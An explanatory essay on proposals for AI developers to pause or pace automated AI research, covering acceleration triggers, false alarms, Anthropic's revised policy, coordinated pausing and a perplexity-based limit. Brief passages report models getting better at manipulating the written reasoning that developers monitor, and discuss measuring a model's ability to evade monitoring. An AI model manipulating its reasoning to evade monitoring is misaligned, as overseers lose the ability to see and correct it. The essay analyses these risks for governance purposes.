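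To avoid stopping for a fluke, Forethought requires three years' worth of software progress within 18 months. But if the pace suddenly tripled, the company would be past the danger threshold for nine months before the test detected it, because the 18-month window would need nine ordinary months and nine tripled ones to reach three years' progress (9 + 27 = 36 months). Forethought accepts a shorter test, one year's progress in six months, if AI is very likely the cause. This would catch the same jump after three months. Forethought also recommends a separate test for sudden change. For example, a company might give each new model ten research tasks and pause if it completed five of them alone, on the theory that a model unable to do so could not triple the pace.

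The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes redirecting automated AI research rather than halting it. Once the research crossed a threshold for severe risk, companies would have incentives to move computing power and staff into safety research, protection against AI-enabled harm, or new uses for existing models. IFP leaves the thresholds to later analysis, but makes a good case for setting them. Many people oppose slowing down because they doubt that AI will accelerate so dramatically, and they would lose little by agreeing to a limit they expect nobody to reach.

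Redirection makes a false alarm less wasteful, since the computers keep doing useful work. But it is easy to reverse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that a company could move its computing power back to capabilities research and produce a sudden spike in progress. Someone would also have to decide which work counts as safety research, and a method for making agents more reliable could easily count as both safety and capabilities research.

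### The case against early triggers

A trigger set low enough to give early warning will sometimes stop research unnecessarily. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. A company that had promised to halt research if progress reached twice its old pace would have nearly done so, although the likely cause was reasoning models, not automated research. METR's time horizons accelerated by only 40%, starting in October, so how close the company came would have depended on which measure it used.

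Anthropic's policy would have prevented this false alarm, because it requires the acceleration to come substantially from automated research. But finding the cause takes time. A year after Anthropic's acceleration began, METR and its critics still disagreed about its causes. Forethought proposes that the company pause at least temporarily while it investigates. It adds that many of the same protections might be necessary even if AI was not the cause, since fast progress is hard to oversee whatever produces it.

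How many false alarms a company should accept depends on what they cost. Let C be the cost of a needless halt, L the extra harm from continuing when a halt was necessary, and p the probability that it is necessary. Halting is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

p > C ÷ (C + L).

The company should halt at a probability of 5% if the harm is 19 times the cost, but wait until 25% if the harm is only three times the cost. People who oppose early triggers can therefore accept that the danger is serious and still argue that the cost is larger than it appears.

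A halt would also mean losing some safety research. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist observes that practical advances in alignment have been closely tied to advances in capability. For example, developers can monitor a model's written reasoning only because they first built models that reason in writing. He calls defence against dangerous AI the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, since people will need capable systems to secure computer networks and stop rogue agents.

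Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds this argument circular because it answers powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument may still hold, since a defender may need a better model than the attacker has. But Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring its models' written reasoning, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating it. If new models weaken this monitoring, the best safety tool, faster than they help to replace it, continuing would also set back safety research. A halt can also exempt some safety research, as OpenAI's did in August.

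A better argument against setting a trigger early and leaving it there is that tests go out of date. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting scores because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and there was little room left to improve. In 2020, a score of 90% might have seemed a sensible trigger, but nobody thought GPT-4.1 could automate AI research when it passed that mark.

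A company needs some way to replace an obsolete test, but it could also replace a test to avoid being bound by it. It could reduce this risk by keeping the old trigger in force until an outside body has approved a new one.

### Anthropic's argument against stopping alone

Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause, arguing that a careful developer that stopped alone would hand the lead to less careful ones. The earlier promise already had an exception. Under the second version of the policy, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. The 2026 version goes further by allowing Anthropic to be the first to cross a threshold without those safeguards.

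Fear of losing a lead is a reasonable objection to an open-ended halt but a poor one to a short halt for a specific repair. If its rivals don't speed up, a company with a three-month lead that stops for two weeks is still eleven weeks ahead, while one that stops for six months ends up three months behind. OpenAI's August pause lasted about two weeks and its September pause lasted six days. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but OpenAI still launched a leading model by mid-November.

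Automated research strengthens the objection. If agents have doubled the pace everywhere, a company that stops for a month falls behind by what used to be two months' progress. A company that pauses alone therefore loses the most ground when a halting rule is most likely to require a pause.

The argument also works for any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals, and every company may think this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. A leading company can say it must stay ahead to keep AI safe, and a company in second place can say it must catch up for the same reason. If both act on this reasoning, neither will stop. Anthropic rightly calls this a collective action problem. The usual remedy is an agreement, but Anthropic's policy does not promise to join a pause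 if its main rivals agree to one.

### Whether a conditional promise is a commitment

Holden Karnofsky advocated the February 2026 change and defended it publicly. He was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. In Mowshowitz's account, Karnofsky thinks the old strategy of specific, binding commitments was a mistake, because a company does not yet know enough to choose them well and may regret them. He prefers ambitious goals that the company can revise. He has written down the circumstances in which he would favour a unilateral pause, but he would not want Anthropic to slow down merely because it could not prevent the theft of its models, even after those models had greatly accelerated AI research.

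Others defended the change on political grounds. The researcher known as davidad argued that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an agreement among many developers, but that this outcome was no longer plausible. Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed and said the company had misjudged how governments and rivals would behave. He thought the new promises still had some weight because they gave outsiders more information they could verify.

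Most of the critics did not want Anthropic to keep a bad rule just because it had promised to. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objected that the company had benefited from the promise and should answer for breaking it. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, and that some used it to justify working there. When an earlier critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

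The critics mainly argue that a promise has to hold even when keeping it hurts the company that made it. They say competition was always the most likely reason for Anthropic to want to continue, so a promise that gives way to competition fails in the very case it was meant for. Mowshowitz expects a rival's behaviour to become an excuse for almost any risk, but says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period and does itself real harm by doing so. Anthropic suspended new general releases at the end of November. This may eventually meet his test, but in early December the suspension was only days old and internal research was still running.

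Karnofsky is right that nobody in 2023 could have written a good permanent rule for the models of 2026. But that supports making binding rules correctable, not doing without them. A company could promise to give six months' public notice before weakening any rule. This would let it fix mistakes while preventing it from dropping a condition in the week a model met it.

A conditional promise can still be meaningful. Mowshowitz argues that a company whose commitment depends on others should say so from the start, which would also give others more reason to join. "We will halt at this threshold if these three companies agree to do the same" is a real commitment because outsiders can see whether the condition holds, which they can't do with "We will halt unless competition makes it unwise."

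### Proposals for a shared pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes what a shared rule might involve. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing it, pause work on similar models, and notify the other developers, who would pause similar work too. The developer would then contain the model, find out why it had failed, and make it safer. No developer would resume until the work met agreed safety thresholds.

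The paper describes four versions of the scheme:

- developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure;
- they agree in advance to pause under certain conditions;
- they all hire the same auditor and pause if any of their models fails its tests;
- the law requires them to test and pause.

Alaga and Schuett leave the threshold open. They want it to be very high, because a pause is so intrusive, but they also consider it crucial not to miss a dangerous model. These aims conflict, as they do when a single company sets its own rule. The scheme also fits automated research less well than it fits weapons or hacking, because in an automated research loop the research itself is the danger. They would have developers stop publishing related research but are less certain that developers should stop doing it.

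Competition law is the main legal obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel. A shared auditor might help, since each company would contract with the auditor and not with its competitors.

Anthropic supported the idea on June 4, 2026, arguing that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. It cited treaties on nuclear missiles as a loose model. The leading developers would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the company gave few specifics and did not answer questions about how the slowdown would work. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told him that he doubted the call was genuine and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one.

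The following week, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

In September, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, and wanted policies such as the Preparedness Framework to become mandatory, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them. He also said that OpenAI would hold off on further scaling unilaterally if necessary, but did not specify a threshold. Anthropic had refused to make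 such a unilateral commitment in February.

Anthropic's position was changing too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly. Karpf reports that both Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably. Their responses did not commit either man to slowing down, so they do not prove Giansiracusa wrong, but they weaken the argument from February that nobody else was willing to consider it.

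### A limit based on perplexity

A shared trigger needs a measure that works for every company. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as that measure. Its logarithm is pretraining loss, and both fall as a model gets better at predicting text.

Developers would agree not to go below a set level until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, included this idea in a broader proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under the proposal, limits on how far AI may exceed human ability would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

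Perplexity has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It also reflects both better algorithms and bigger computers. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers this a clear improvement on limits that count only computing power, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

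On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He also raised three objections, which 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes. The first is that loss doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The later o3 scored 149 at roughly the same loss. At Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15 points a year, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 represent about a year and a half of progress that a limit on loss would not have prevented. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

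Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to words containing Z that appear in the test, but it could still be extremely capable.

A much smaller distortion would be enough. Suppose that, at one word in every hundred, a model gave the correct word only a tenth of the probability it otherwise would. Using natural logarithms, its loss would rise by

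0.01 × ln 10 ≈ 0.023.

OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, so this distortion would have hidden a year of progress. Loss has fallen much faster since February, and at that pace the same distortion would hide less than two months of progress. To hide a year at that pace, a company would have to distort about 7% of the words.

Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors would probably catch blatant cheating. Auditors could read the training code and data, or train the model a little more to see whether hidden ability returned. They would find it harder to judge a company that had changed how it divides text into pieces, or had trained its model to do something other than predict the next piece, because the company might have good technical reasons for either change.

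Kaplan's last objection is that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The third is the closest to a trigger for automated research, but METR and Anthropic have found it hard to measure.

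A limit on perplexity would not stop the research loop. Agents could keep searching for better algorithms in small experiments, and the company could apply them all once the limit rose. In Anthropic's example, algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, so a six-month limit would leave a 1.7-fold improvement unused. If agents had raised the pace to Anthropic's threshold of 27-fold a year, the unused improvement would be about 5.2-fold. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could leak or steal these unused advances. They also think it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

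They support the proposal anyway. A delay followed by faster progress is worse than no delay only if the rush does more harm than the extra time did good. Developers could also prevent a rush by raising the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well, which would bring the limit much closer to a halt in automated research.

### Who would apply a shared limit

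Larsen and colleagues support the limit only if a reasonable third party applies it, and Pachocki did not specify one. Without one, a shared trigger would have the same weakness as OpenAI's own threshold, because each company would decide whether it had complied. The third party would need access to unreleased models and their training data, which is more than most outside evaluators had in 2026.

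Karpf objects to letting the companies set the pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but concludes that the industry should not regulate itself. The companies' disagreement over perplexity gives his view some support. Each company has private information about which measure would restrict it least, and outsiders cannot tell how much this affects its technical judgement. Kaplan's objections appear sound on the evidence he published, but Anthropic would also have had a self-interested reason to raise them if perplexity was the measure on which it was closest to a limit.

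A common limit also affects companies unequally, stopping the leader first and letting the others continue until they reach it too. The leader loses its advantage, but no careless rival can lawfully overtake it, which answers Anthropic's main objection to stopping alone. This works only if the limit binds every company close to the frontier, because one capable developer outside the agreement could overtake the others.
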